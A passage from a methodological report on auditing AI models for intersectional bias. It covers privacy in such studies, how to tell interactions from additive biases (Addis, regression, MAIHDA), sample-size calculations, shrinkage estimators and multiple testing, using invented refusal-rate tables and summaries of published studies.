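Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each one instead of an average. The benefits charity in the previous section, for example, could test imperfect English both with messages written by people learning the language and with a stated biography. If the assistant omits the deadline only after the biography, the problem would affect few claimants, because few would write such a sentence. If it omits the deadline when answering the learners' own messages, the charity should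 fix the problem before launch.

### Consent and privacy

OpenAI's name swaps required no demographic data, but the study did use private chats. The company therefore removed personal details, excluded chats where such analysis was not permitted, and left most of the reading to the grader. The human raters saw only requests from public collections. Because the chats are private, outsiders cannot rerun the study on the same data.

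The raters also gave personal data. Their consent form listed gender, race and country, and stated that researchers might later share the data publicly after removing identifying details. Eloundou and colleagues describe safeguards for the ChatGPT users whose messages they replayed, but no equivalent form.

Wang and colleagues studied personalised accounts without collecting people's chat histories. Participants, who were paid $12 an hour, pasted each question into their own account and copied the answer into a survey. An answer can still reveal something about the person, such as their home city if it lists local restaurants. The procedure also limits the size of the test, because people dropped out of longer surveys in the pilot.

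Having a model infer users' demographics from their chats, instead of asking users directly, would be intrusive, and it works badly. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven attributes. For only two of them, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than always choosing the most common group. It too often labelled people as male, under 35 or native speakers, so an evaluation based on its labels would count many people from smaller groups as part of the majority.

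Combining attributes increases the risk of identifying someone, even when no single attribute would do so. One dataset used by Neplenbroek and colleagues has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Splitting 20 people by two genders, three age bands and four religions gives 24 subgroups, so many participants would be alone in theirs. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing only broad combinations and restricting access to the full data. They should also explain the risk before asking for consent, since a volunteer who is willing to state her age and religion may not realise that, together with her country, they could reveal which chats are hers.

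## Telling an interaction from two separate biases

When one subgroup has the worst result, many audits call that result intersectional if the subgroup fares worse than people who have only one of its attributes. Rahul and colleagues call this rule the single-attribute criterion and show that two separate biases are enough to satisfy it.

The invented refusal table at the start of this report shows why. The assistant refused 6% of harmless requests from native speakers with less schooling and 7% from non-native speakers with more schooling. The additive prediction for non-native speakers with less schooling was 9%. An assistant that refused exactly 9% of their requests would show no interaction, but the criterion would still flag the subgroup because 9% is higher than both 6% and 7%. The same thing happens whenever two attributes each make outcomes worse and their effects add.

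The same thing happens when a test has several outcomes. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a model rates how anxious and how depressed various people are. Compared with a Hindu man, it gives a woman 3 more points of anxiety and a Muslim 4 more points of depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman gets both increases. On a graph with anxiety on one axis and depression on the other, her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Because 5 is larger than either 3 or 4, the criterion reports an intersectional bias, even though the combination has no effect beyond the two separate biases.

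The criterion can also miss a real interaction. Suppose one attribute raises the anxiety score by 3 points and another lowers it by 4, so the additive prediction is 1 point below the reference. If the model puts people with both attributes 3 points below the reference, it departs from the prediction by 2 points. The criterion doesn't flag them, because 3 points is less than the 4-point effect of the second attribute alone. For two effects of equal size that don't interact, Rahul and colleagues prove that the criterion is satisfied whenever the angle between the effects is less than 120 degrees, so it flags all such pairs except those that strongly oppose each other.

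In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain science and maths problems for invented Indian and American students. The prompts described a student to teach or told the model to take the student's perspective, so the students were not users. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles differed by up to 2.55 grade levels of reading difficulty. The paper calls the effects non-additive because such gaps are larger than any single attribute predicts.

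Half a dozen separate penalties could add up to a gap of that size. The variance in the explanations' grade level also rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as the researchers added attributes to the profiles, but addition would produce that too, because each new attribute brings some variation of its own. The paper's figures on disability are more relevant to whether there is an interaction. Disabled students from Scheduled Tribes, an officially recognised disadvantaged group, got explanations 1.06 grade levels simpler than non-disabled students from those tribes. The penalty was 0.74 in the General category and 0.54 among Scheduled Castes. If the effects of disability and caste simply added together, the three penalties would be equal. However, the significance test reported with the 1.06 figure compares disabled with non-disabled students, so it does not show whether the penalties differ significantly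 from one another.

### Comparing a subgroup with the sum of its parts

Rahul and colleagues propose Addis, a five-step method that compares each subgroup with its additive prediction. They applied it to their 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, which the researchers also condensed into nine scores, such as extraversion, anxiety and depression.

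1. **Predict every persona's scores by addition.** A linear regression gives each attribute value its own effect and includes no interaction terms:

   ŷ = c + β(gender) + β(age) + β(orientation) + β(class) + β(religion) + β(caste)

The model includes all six attributes because a subgroup might happen to contain more poor personas than usual. A model with only two attributes could mistake the effect of poverty for an interaction.

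2. **Measure how far each subgroup is from its prediction.** For the personas who share the values *a* and *b*, the researchers average the differences between actual scores *y* and predicted scores ŷ, then take the length of the result:

   δ(*a*, *b*) = ‖ average of (*y* − ŷ) ‖

They call δ the additive residual distance. In the example of the Muslim woman, δ is 0 if she has exactly 3 more points of anxiety and 4 of depression. If her scores are 1.5 points away from that position in any direction, δ is 1.5.

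3. **Build datasets that have no interactions.** The researchers keep each persona's predicted scores, flip the sign of the leftover difference at random, and add the two together. Suppose every persona in a subgroup scores 1 point below its prediction for anxiety. After the flips, about half score 1 point above and half 1 point below, so the average returns to roughly zero. The main effects remain, because they are part of the prediction. The researchers do this 2,000 times and recalculate δ each time.

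4. **Make large and small subgroups comparable.** Small subgroups stray further from their predictions by chance. The researchers therefore convert each δ into a *z* score, which expresses how unusual it is for that particular subgroup.

5. **Set one threshold for all subgroups.** They tested the 738 pairs of values that at least 50 personas shared. From each artificial dataset they recorded the largest *z* among the 738, and they flagged a real subgroup only if its *z* exceeded 95% of those maxima. This aims to keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search, at 5%.

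The third step differs most from earlier practice. Other audits often compare their results with what would happen if identity had no effect, for example by shuffling the identity labels among the answers. Shuffling removes the main effects along with any interaction, so a subgroup affected by two separate biases will easily stand out from shuffled data even if the biases only add.

### How the two approaches compare

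To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from three models' real answers, keeping the main effects but removing the interactions, so any interaction a method flagged was a false alarm. They then added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

| Method | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
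| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Single-attribute criterion, main effects kept | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Addis | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The middle row separates two faults. Keeping the main effects in the comparison data almost eliminates the false alarms, so the shuffling had caused them. But the criterion still misses two thirds of the interactions, because it measures distance from the average person instead of from the additive prediction. When a planted interaction moved a subgroup further in the direction of its main effects, the repaired criterion and Addis both found about nine in ten. When the interaction moved the subgroup at a right angle to that direction, for example by changing extraversion in a subgroup whose main effects were on anxiety, the repaired criterion found 35% and Addis found 97%.

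The 84% probably overstates Addis's performance. The planted pattern copied subgroups that Addis had flagged in real answers, and the paper acknowledges that this made the comparison unfair. When the whole interaction was in a single question, Addis found only 53%.

On the real answers of 13 open models, the criterion with shuffled labels flagged 7.1% of the 738 subgroups on average, or about 52, and Addis flagged 3.0%, or about 22. Both flagged only about nine of the same subgroups, so besides raising false alarms, the criterion missed more than half of the subgroups that Addis flagged.

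Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. A typical model gave queer transgender personas anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from the two labels separately. This result depended on the prompt wording. Scores were lower than expected in 10 of 13 models with the original prompts, but in only 5 of 12 with one rewording and 1 of 12 with another.

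About half of the flagged subgroups reappeared when the researchers tested five models on new personas. A strong interaction can also affect the results for neighbouring subgroups, as it does in the refusal table when the predictions start from the overall mean. After the researchers accounted for queer transgender personas, the result for queer men remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had shown it. A single flagged subgroup is therefore a weak finding, much weaker than a pairing that stands out in every model.

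The researchers also used sets of four personas, like those in the previous section, that were identical except for two labels. In one set, they changed Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction between caste and class was clearly larger than the interaction in a control set, where they changed adult to senior citizen and middle class to upper middle class. The main test had missed the caste and class interaction because many combinations of the two had fewer than 50 personas. The researchers also used these sets to confirm the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 models.

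All these figures concern people described to a model, so the 3.0% does not estimate how often an assistant treats combinations of users differently. δ is also a length without a sign, so it can't show whether a subgroup is better or worse off.

### Evidence from cues about the user

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tested interactions between cues about the user. Five small open models each recommended five films after each invented dialogue. Of the 405 interactions the researchers examined, 12 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, all in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films associated with a racial group by 26 percentage points if other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points if they suggested a man. The study used only 50 dialogues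 for each combination, so it could have missed weaker interactions.

The paper also reports that two kinds of hint together moved the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, so it is weaker evidence against addition than it looks. Each shift is a distance between two sets of film descriptions, and almost any change to a dialogue probably alters the list a little. Adding two distances counts that background change twice. A separate comparison used the share of films associated with each group and subtracted the background change. Only 3 of its 180 departures from addition were significant.

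### Interaction regression and MAIHDA

The usual way to test for an interaction is to add a term for it to a regression. For the refusal table, the equation would be:

refusal rate = 4 + 3 × (non-native) + 2 × (less schooling) + 4 × (non-native and less schooling)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the user and 0 if it doesn't. The last coefficient is the 4-point interaction, which, unlike δ, can be positive or negative. This is enough for an evaluator studying one outcome and two attributes.

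This problem becomes harder to manage with many outcomes and attributes. In the tests by Rahul and colleagues, separate regressions for each questionnaire item produced a false alarm in every dataset when they used standard errors that assume equal noise in all subgroups. With standard errors that allow for unequal noise, regression did nearly as well as Addis on the nine scores, finding 76% of the planted interactions while Addis found 84%. Regression also found 97% of the interactions that affected only one question, but about half of its flags in that test were wrong.

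Epidemiologists often use another method, called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar data for 33,000 people. Crossing sex, race, education, income and age gives 384 subgroups, called strata. A regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients, whereas MAIHDA needs 13 and one figure for how much the strata vary around the values those 13 predict.

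The analyst fits two models. The simpler one treats each person's result as an overall mean, plus a deviation for the person's stratum, plus an individual deviation:

*y* = β₀ + *u*(stratum) + *e*(person)

In the simulated data, 9.4% of the total variance was between strata. The second model adds the main effects of the five attributes, so each *u* now measures how far a stratum departs from its additive prediction. This departure is the stratum's interaction. The between-strata share fell to 0.9%, and the main effects accounted for 91% of the differences between strata.

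To apply this to an assistant, an evaluator could treat each answer as an individual and each user subgroup as a stratum. The first model would show how much of the variation in answers is between subgroups. Dividing users more finely doesn't necessarily raise this share. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, analysed a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations and found no significant relationship between the number of strata and the share of variance between them.

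MAIHDA pulls the estimates for small strata towards their additive predictions. This guards against false alarms, but Evans and colleagues warn that it can also hide real interactions. The summary figures can hide problems too, because one badly treated stratum among 384 hardly affects them. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes a dispute over what MAIHDA reveals about intersectional disadvantage, in which the method's developers called their critics' concerns unfounded.

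Addis can examine many outcomes together but only pairs of attributes, while MAIHDA crosses all the attributes but usually handles one outcome. On questionnaire-style data without planted interactions, MAIHDA raised a false alarm in 97% of datasets and Addis in 20%. That comparison puts MAIHDA at a disadvantage, because it is mainly a way of describing inequality and doesn't control the family-wise error rate. An evaluator who wants an overview of a large table could reasonably start with MAIHDA, then check any striking subgroup with a new set of four requests.

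### Adding or multiplying

Even 20% is four times Addis's target rate. This happens because questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction. Rahul and colleagues give the example of an underlying score of 2.2 on an item where scores above 2.5 become a 3. Two attributes each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The 20% excludes flags for subgroups in which rounding had created an interaction large enough to detect. With those included, Addis flagged something in 40% of the datasets.

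A refusal is an extreme form of rounding, because the assistant either answers or doesn't. Suppose it refuses when its internal estimate of how risky a request is passes a threshold. Two cues that each raise the estimate a little might rarely cause a refusal alone but often cause one together. The refusal rates would then show an interaction even though the cues' effects on the estimate only add up.

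The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, depends on whether the scale is additive or multiplicative. In the refusal table, less schooling raises the refusal rate from 4% to 6%, and being a non-native speaker raises it from 4% to 7%. Adding the increases gives an expected refusal rate of 9% for non-native speakers with less schooling (4 + 2 + 3), while multiplying the ratios gives 10.5% (4 × 1.5 × 1.75).

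| Actual refusal rate | Compared with addition (9%) | Compared with multiplication (10.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | No interaction | Lower than predicted |
| 10% | Higher than predicted | Lower than predicted |
| 10.5% | Higher than predicted | No interaction |
| 13% | Higher than predicted | Higher than predicted |

The 13% in the original table exceeds both predictions. If it were 10%, two competent evaluators could report opposite results from the same data. When both attributes raise the rate, the two predictions always differ, so a result that shows no interaction on one scale must show one on the other.

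Logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies odds and would predict 10.3% here. Evans and colleagues advise converting logistic results back into probabilities, which are easier to interpret, but the converted prediction still comes from multiplying odds. The interaction would therefore be 13 − 10.3 = 2.7 percentage points, instead of the 4 points from an additive comparison.

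Percentage points are the better choice for deciding who needs help, because they show how many requests are affected. Of every 1,000 harmless requests from this subgroup, the assistant refuses 130, which is 40 more than we would expect from adding the two separate biases. A ratio of 2, by contrast, could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. Ratios can be useful for comparing two versions of an assistant with very different overall refusal rates. Evaluators should choose a scale before seeing the results and publish the rate for every subgroup, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale.

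### Who is served worst

The size of a subgroup's gap and the size of its interaction can diverge widely, as they do for these three invented assistants:

| Requests refused | Native, more schooling | Native, less schooling | Non-native, more schooling | Non-native, less schooling | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 0 points |
| Assistant B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 8% | +4 points |
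| Assistant C | 4% | 12% | 14% | 18% | −4 points |

All three assistants give their worst service to non-native speakers with less schooling. These users would be much better off with Assistant B, even though it is the only one that treats them worse than its two separate biases added together would predict. An audit that reported only positive interactions would flag B and pass A.

The simulated health data have the same feature. Predicted diabetes rates ranged from 4.9% in the healthiest stratum to 40.5% in the least healthy, yet main effects accounted for 92% of the variation between strata. The highest rate was among Black women over 60 with little schooling and a low-to-middle income, although women had slightly lower rates than men on average.

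Real opinions also add up in this way. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, calculated how the answers of different American subgroups differed from the national average in 15 waves of a Pew Research Center survey. For people with two identities, such as Black Republicans, the difference was close to the sum of the differences for each identity. The squared distance from the national average was still 2.5 times as large for subgroups with three identities as for those with one, so the distance itself grew about 1.6 times. People with several less common identities can end up far from the average without any interaction. (When language models played these people, they mostly answered as if a persona with two identities had only one.)

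Measuring the interaction helps a developer choose a repair. If the effects only add, removing the language bias and the schooling bias separately brings the worst-served subgroup from 9% down to everybody else's rate of 4%, and that subgroup gains most because it benefits from both repairs. If the subgroup's rate is 13% because of a 4-point interaction, the same two repairs would leave it at 8%, and the developer would have to study that combination directly.

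Eliminating the interaction is a poor goal in itself. The assistant in the original table could do it by raising its refusal rate for non-native speakers with more schooling from 7% to 11%. The additive prediction for non-native speakers with less schooling would then rise to 4 + 2 + 7 = 13%, which is their actual rate. The interaction would disappear, but one subgroup would get worse service and none would get better service.

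### What the numbers leave out

Critics such as Kong, who think subgroup tables neglect oppression, could also object that this arithmetic does not capture what they mean by intersectionality. *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a systematic review, notes similar concerns about the theory's spread to new disciplines.

Rahul and colleagues turn Crenshaw's statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" into something a test can measure, which they call a working definition. It can't be the whole theory because, as Evans and colleagues point out, intersectionality concerns people's experiences within systems such as racism and sexism, whereas a statistical interaction concerns the effect of those experiences on one outcome. An experience can be specific to Black women without producing an interaction in the outcome that researchers happened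 to measure.

The objection is right that any single table can miss a difference in how groups are treated, but the claim that numbers could never capture it is too strong. Suppose an assistant refuses 9% of requests from each of two groups, politely in one case and with a remark about the user's small village in the other. A table of refusal rates would show no difference between them. Somebody has to read the answers to notice the insult. Evaluators can then define it, count it and compare how often each subgroup gets it.

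Some omissions also come from researchers' habits rather than from counting itself. *Intersectionality-based quantitative health research and sex/gender sensitivity*, a scoping review, found that every study it included used sex or gender, but none used categories beyond male and female. Rahul and co-authors added transgender personas, and some of their strongest results concerned those personas.

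Evans and colleagues also warn that publishing gaps between groups without explaining them can encourage readers to blame biology. A test with identical requests gives readers much less reason to do so, because the supposed users have all done the same thing and the assistant has responded to a signal of who they are.

An audit can't confirm the intersectional framework by finding an interaction or refute it by finding none. If an audit flags 3% of subgroups, that is evidence about the models it tested, and a theorist who expected 0% or 50% would have no reason to abandon the framework.

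## What small subgroups allow

Comparing a subgroup with its additive prediction requires data from every cell of the table, and the number of people in each cell falls quickly as attributes are combined. Herlihy and colleagues used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were female, 620 of those women were over 80, and 6 of the 620 were Hispanic. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 subgroups. Eight had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

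A perfect result from 25 people is weak evidence that an assistant serves their subgroup well. Suppose each person makes one harmless request and the assistant refuses none. If its true refusal rate for the subgroup were 11%, this would still happen about one time in 20 (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore can't rule out a rate of about 11%, nearly three times the 4% for the best-served group in the invented refusal table. With 6 people, the same result can't rule out a rate of 39%.

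When a small subgroup has no refusals, the textbook margin of error is zero and therefore unhelpful. Special formulas exist for such cases, and *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, switches to one for a common accuracy measure when a group has 50 members or fewer.

Bad service to a small subgroup is also hard to prove. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group's outcomes must be bad, given the group's size, before the result counts as evidence of a disadvantage. The table applies the same idea to an assistant that refuses 4.5% of requests overall, using an exact one-sided test at the 5% level.

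| People in the subgroup | Fewest refusals that count as evidence | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% |

If the true refusal rate for a subgroup of 25 were 13%, the assistant would produce at least four refusals only about 41% of the time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" to mean the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity an evaluator wants to measure.

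### How many users a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups with refusal rates *p* and *q*, the number of users needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Distinguishing the 4% and 6% in the refusal table requires an *n* of 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 users per group if each sends one request. Distinguishing 4% from 13% takes only about 150 per group, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

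An interaction involves all four cells, so the formula adds four terms of the form *p*(1 − *p*) instead of two. For the 4-point interaction in the table, that gives 7.85 × 0.273 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,340 users per cell and 5,360 in all. An evaluator with 300 users could show that the assistant refuses non-native speakers with less schooling more often than native speakers with more schooling, but would need about 18 times as many users to show that two separate biases don't fully explain the gap.

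The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why interactions cost so much in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Take *N* users, split evenly over four cells, whose individual results have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect compares one half of the users with the other half, so its standard error is

√(σ² ÷ (*N*/2) + σ² ÷ (*N*/2)) = 2σ ÷ √*N*

An interaction depends on four averages that each come from a quarter of the users:

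√(4 × σ² ÷ (*N*/4)) = 4σ ÷ √*N*

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard error shrinks with the square root of *N*, so matching the main effect's precision takes four times as many users. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the standard error must be halved again, which brings the total to sixteen times as many users.

In the refusal table, the main effect of schooling and the interaction are both 4 points. Detecting the main effect takes about 335 users per cell, while detecting the interaction takes the 1,340 already calculated. If the interaction were only 2 points, the evaluator would need about 5,360 users per cell, or more than 21,000 in total.

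The factor of sixteen rests on Gelman's assumption that interactions are typically half as large as main effects. He thinks this is reasonable when an effect varies somewhat between groups but keeps its direction. But if an assistant reacted to schooling only among non-native speakers, the interaction would be twice as large as the main effect, and estimating either one would take the same number of users.

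Running the study anyway and hoping for a significant result is a bad idea. With 335 users per cell, the chance of detecting a 2-point interaction is about 10%. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it must reach 5.6 points to be significant, nearly three times the true effect. In Gelman's simulation of this situation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect. If a small audit finds a large interaction, the true interaction is quite possibly modest or zero.

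All these figures assume groups of equal size. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier guidance did not cover unequal groups. Unequal sizes can greatly reduce the chance of detecting an interaction. In the earlier example with 10,000 users, only 100 were non-native speakers with less schooling, and the chance of detecting the 4-point interaction is about 20%. With 5,360 users spread evenly, it would be 80%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 100 users, so adding another 10,000 native speakers would hardly reduce it. An evaluator who can choose whom to recruit should spend the money on the smallest group.

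### Merging, dropping and borrowing

According to Herlihy and colleagues, evaluators usually deal with very small subgroups by leaving them out or by merging them into a category such as "other". Merging gives a larger sample, but the combined group may not be meaningful. If an assistant refuses 20% of requests from 100 Somali speakers and 4% from 400 Dutch speakers, the rate for "other languages" is 7.2%, which is wrong for both. Leaving a group out, as New York City's rule allows for small categories, avoids misdescribing it but doesn't show how the system treats those people.

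A better option is to keep the subgroup and borrow information from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates inwards. In its simplest form:

estimate = *w* × (the subgroup's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the rate predicted from all groups)

*w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *s*²)

*V* is the variance of the true rates between subgroups, and *s*² is the sampling variance of this subgroup's own rate. Suppose the overall refusal rate is 7.5% and true subgroup rates typically differ from it by 4 points, so *V* is 16. In one subgroup, the assistant refused 5 of 25 users, or 20%. With so few users, *s*² is about 28 and the weight *w* is 0.37, so the estimate is 0.37 × 20 + 0.63 × 7.5, or about 12%. If the assistant had refused 80 of 400 users, also 20%, *w* would be 0.90 and the estimate about 19%.

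Shrinkage reduces error on average, because an extreme rate in a tiny group is usually partly luck. Drug trials have the same problem with subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict results better than standard estimates.

### Structured regression

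Herlihy and colleagues let the data decide how much to borrow and from whom. Their structured regression works as follows.

1. **Calculate each subgroup's raw result.** This is *Z*(*a*), for example the share of patients in subgroup *a* whom a system selects for extra care.

2. **Describe each subgroup with a list of features φ.** In the diabetes data there are 42 indicators of identity: one for each of the 32 subgroups, four for race, four for age and two for gender. Seven further features describe the patients' health, such as their average number of earlier hospital visits.

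3. **Write the true result as a sum.**

   μ(*a*) = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(*a*) + θ₂φ₂(*a*) + …

   The effect of being over 80 appears in the sum for every subgroup of that age, so all of them help to estimate it.

4. **Choose the θs that make this total as small as possible:**

   Σ (*n*ₐ ÷ σ²) × (μ(*a*) − *Z*(*a*))² + λ × Σ |θⱼ|

The first part penalises distance from the raw results and gives more weight to subgroups with more members (*n*ₐ). The second part penalises every effect the model uses, so an effect that the data barely support drops to zero.

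5. **Tune λ.** At zero, the method returns the raw results. At a very high value, every subgroup gets the same average. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on nine tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the last tenth, ten times over.

To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew every subgroup's true result. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared five methods on six measures, including accuracy and the share of high-risk patients the system missed. The other four methods were the raw results, two classical shrinkage methods (James–Stein and empirical Bayes), and an earlier Bayesian regression called model-based metrics.

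Structured regression and the two classical methods were all much more accurate than the raw results, with the largest gains for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The three methods differed only slightly from one another. Structured regression tended to do best on small subgroups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better on large ones. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from model-based metrics were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

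Narrowing an interval by a fifth is useful, but an estimate from 6 patients is still far less precise than one from 600. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether the share of high-risk patients the system missed varied between groups, and found no significant variation. They said explicitly that this did not show the system treated everyone equally, because the samples were too small to tell.

### Newer estimators

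*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also starts by adding up effects. It models each subgroup's error rate as this additive prediction plus a remainder specific to that subgroup. It estimates the typical size of each attribute's effects and of the remainders, using a formula that predicts the method's error from the same data, so it doesn't have to set any data aside.

SureMap can also use test results from other organisations. Many companies buy the same model, and each tests it on its own few users. They only need to share each group's average, its size and an estimate of the variance, not the underlying records. Khodak and colleagues simulated this with census data, treating 50 US states and territories as separate customers of one model that predicts income. Using the other customers' results halved the error of the raw estimates for a typical customer and improved the estimates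 for all but two of the 50. In a second test, on speech recognition, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every customer. Two customers were enough for some benefit. A charity testing a benefits assistant could gain a lot if the model's developer published these summary statistics.

Side information, such as how hard each question is, can improve estimates for small groups more than pooling does. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The same statistics apply when the groups are users instead of tasks. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and simple pooling barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the way the task types were grouped and each question's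 difficulty, judged from earlier models' results. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, likewise got more precise estimates by balancing each topic's own result against a prediction from other topics.

For an assistant, the side information could be a grading model's rating of every answer. Suppose the grader marks 10% of the 2,000 answers to one subgroup as poor. People then check a random 50 of the 2,000 and mark 4 percentage points more of them as poor than the grader did, so the corrected estimate is 14%. The checked answers have to come from the same subgroup, because a grader can be reliable for one group and not for another, as OpenAI's grader was.

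A weak predictor can increase the error. When Kawano and colleagues used the answers of a single small model in this way, without adjusting for how little they predicted, the error rose from 8.2 to about 10.5 points. A method that first estimates how much to rely on the predictor avoided most of that increase.

No estimator can correct for a badly chosen sample. Kawano and colleagues sampled from conversations that users had rated, drawing rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, much as a company does when it reviews mainly complaints. As the sample grew, the error hardly fell but the intervals narrowed, so they missed the true value increasingly often.

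### When pooling hides the worst-served subgroup

Pooling assumes that a subgroup probably resembles related subgroups. That assumption fails for the subgroup an intersectional evaluation is meant to find, one that a system treats unlike any other. The subgroup of 25 had a raw refusal rate of 20% and a pooled rate of 12%. If the true rate is 20%, the pooled rate understates the subgroup's gap from the average by nearly two thirds.

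Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found the same weakness in its smallest groups, where heavy pooling increased the error if the borrowed information came from a source unlike the group being estimated.

Pulling estimates towards the additive prediction, as MAIHDA does, is gentler because it keeps the two separate biases, but it still shrinks the interaction. In one of Khodak and colleagues' comparisons, most of SureMap's benefit came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects, and modelling pairs of attributes made one customer's estimates slightly worse. Shrinking the interaction is sensible if the aim is the smallest average error over all subgroups. But a pooled estimate is a poor test of whether one combination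 gets unusually bad service, because it is calculated on the assumption that this is unlikely.

The practical course is to publish the raw count, the pooled estimate and an interval side by side. From "5 of 25 refused, pooled estimate 12%", a reader can see that data from people outside the subgroup lowered the estimate from 20% to 12%. For a developer deciding whether to release a product, the upper end of the interval matters more than either estimate. If a refusal rate that high would be unacceptable, the developer should recruit more people from the subgroup.

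### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

Many audits sum up their results with the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Chance alone makes this number grow as the groups become smaller and more numerous. Suppose that an assistant refuses exactly 10% of requests from everybody, and that an evaluator divides 5,000 users in different ways:

| Number of groups | Users in each | Expected gap between highest and lowest rate |
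|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2 points |
| 20 | 250 | 7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 21 points |

The assistant treats everyone alike in all three rows. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, ran a fuller simulation that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, with and without real differences between them. They tested six common summaries, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance between groups, and all six overstated the true differences. A model can therefore seem more biased by language than by age simply because the evaluator recorded 40 languages and 15 age bands.

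For the variance, the size of the overstatement is known:

expected variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + average sampling variance

An evaluator can estimate the average sampling variance and subtract it from the variance of the observed rates. With 100 groups of 50 and a true rate of 10% in every group, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.0018. The average sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50 = 0.0018, so the corrected variance is about zero.

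The usual way to measure the uncertainty of that figure, the bootstrap, also introduces error. The analyst draws new samples from the existing data many times and recalculates the result each time. Each redraw adds a second layer of chance variation, which again makes the groups look more different than they are. In simulations where all groups were equal, 95% bootstrap intervals around the corrected variance never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues subtract both layers, and their intervals contained the true value 93% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the scenario.

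For a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, the ordinary calculation showed clear differences by race and by age in how often the model recognised high earners. The method's corrected intervals for those differences included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference but didn't prove there was none.

A corrected variance doesn't identify the group with the problem. An evaluator who needs the largest gap can simulate how large it would be by chance. Each simulation gives every group the same rate and generates results with the real group sizes, and the evaluator repeats this a few thousand times. The real gap is notable if it exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. The additive-residual method in the previous section sets its threshold in much the same way.

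Raw gaps exaggerate differences between subgroups and pooled estimates understate them, so two honest reports on the same data could reach different conclusions about whether an assistant is fair. Each report should state whether its figures are raw or pooled.

### Testing many subgroups at once

Testing each of 32 subgroups at the 5% level gives an 81% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing is wrong and the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup is tested at about the 0.16% level. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false alarm across all the tests, to at most 5%, but it roughly doubles the sample needed to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 6%, from 1,860 to about 3,800 per group.

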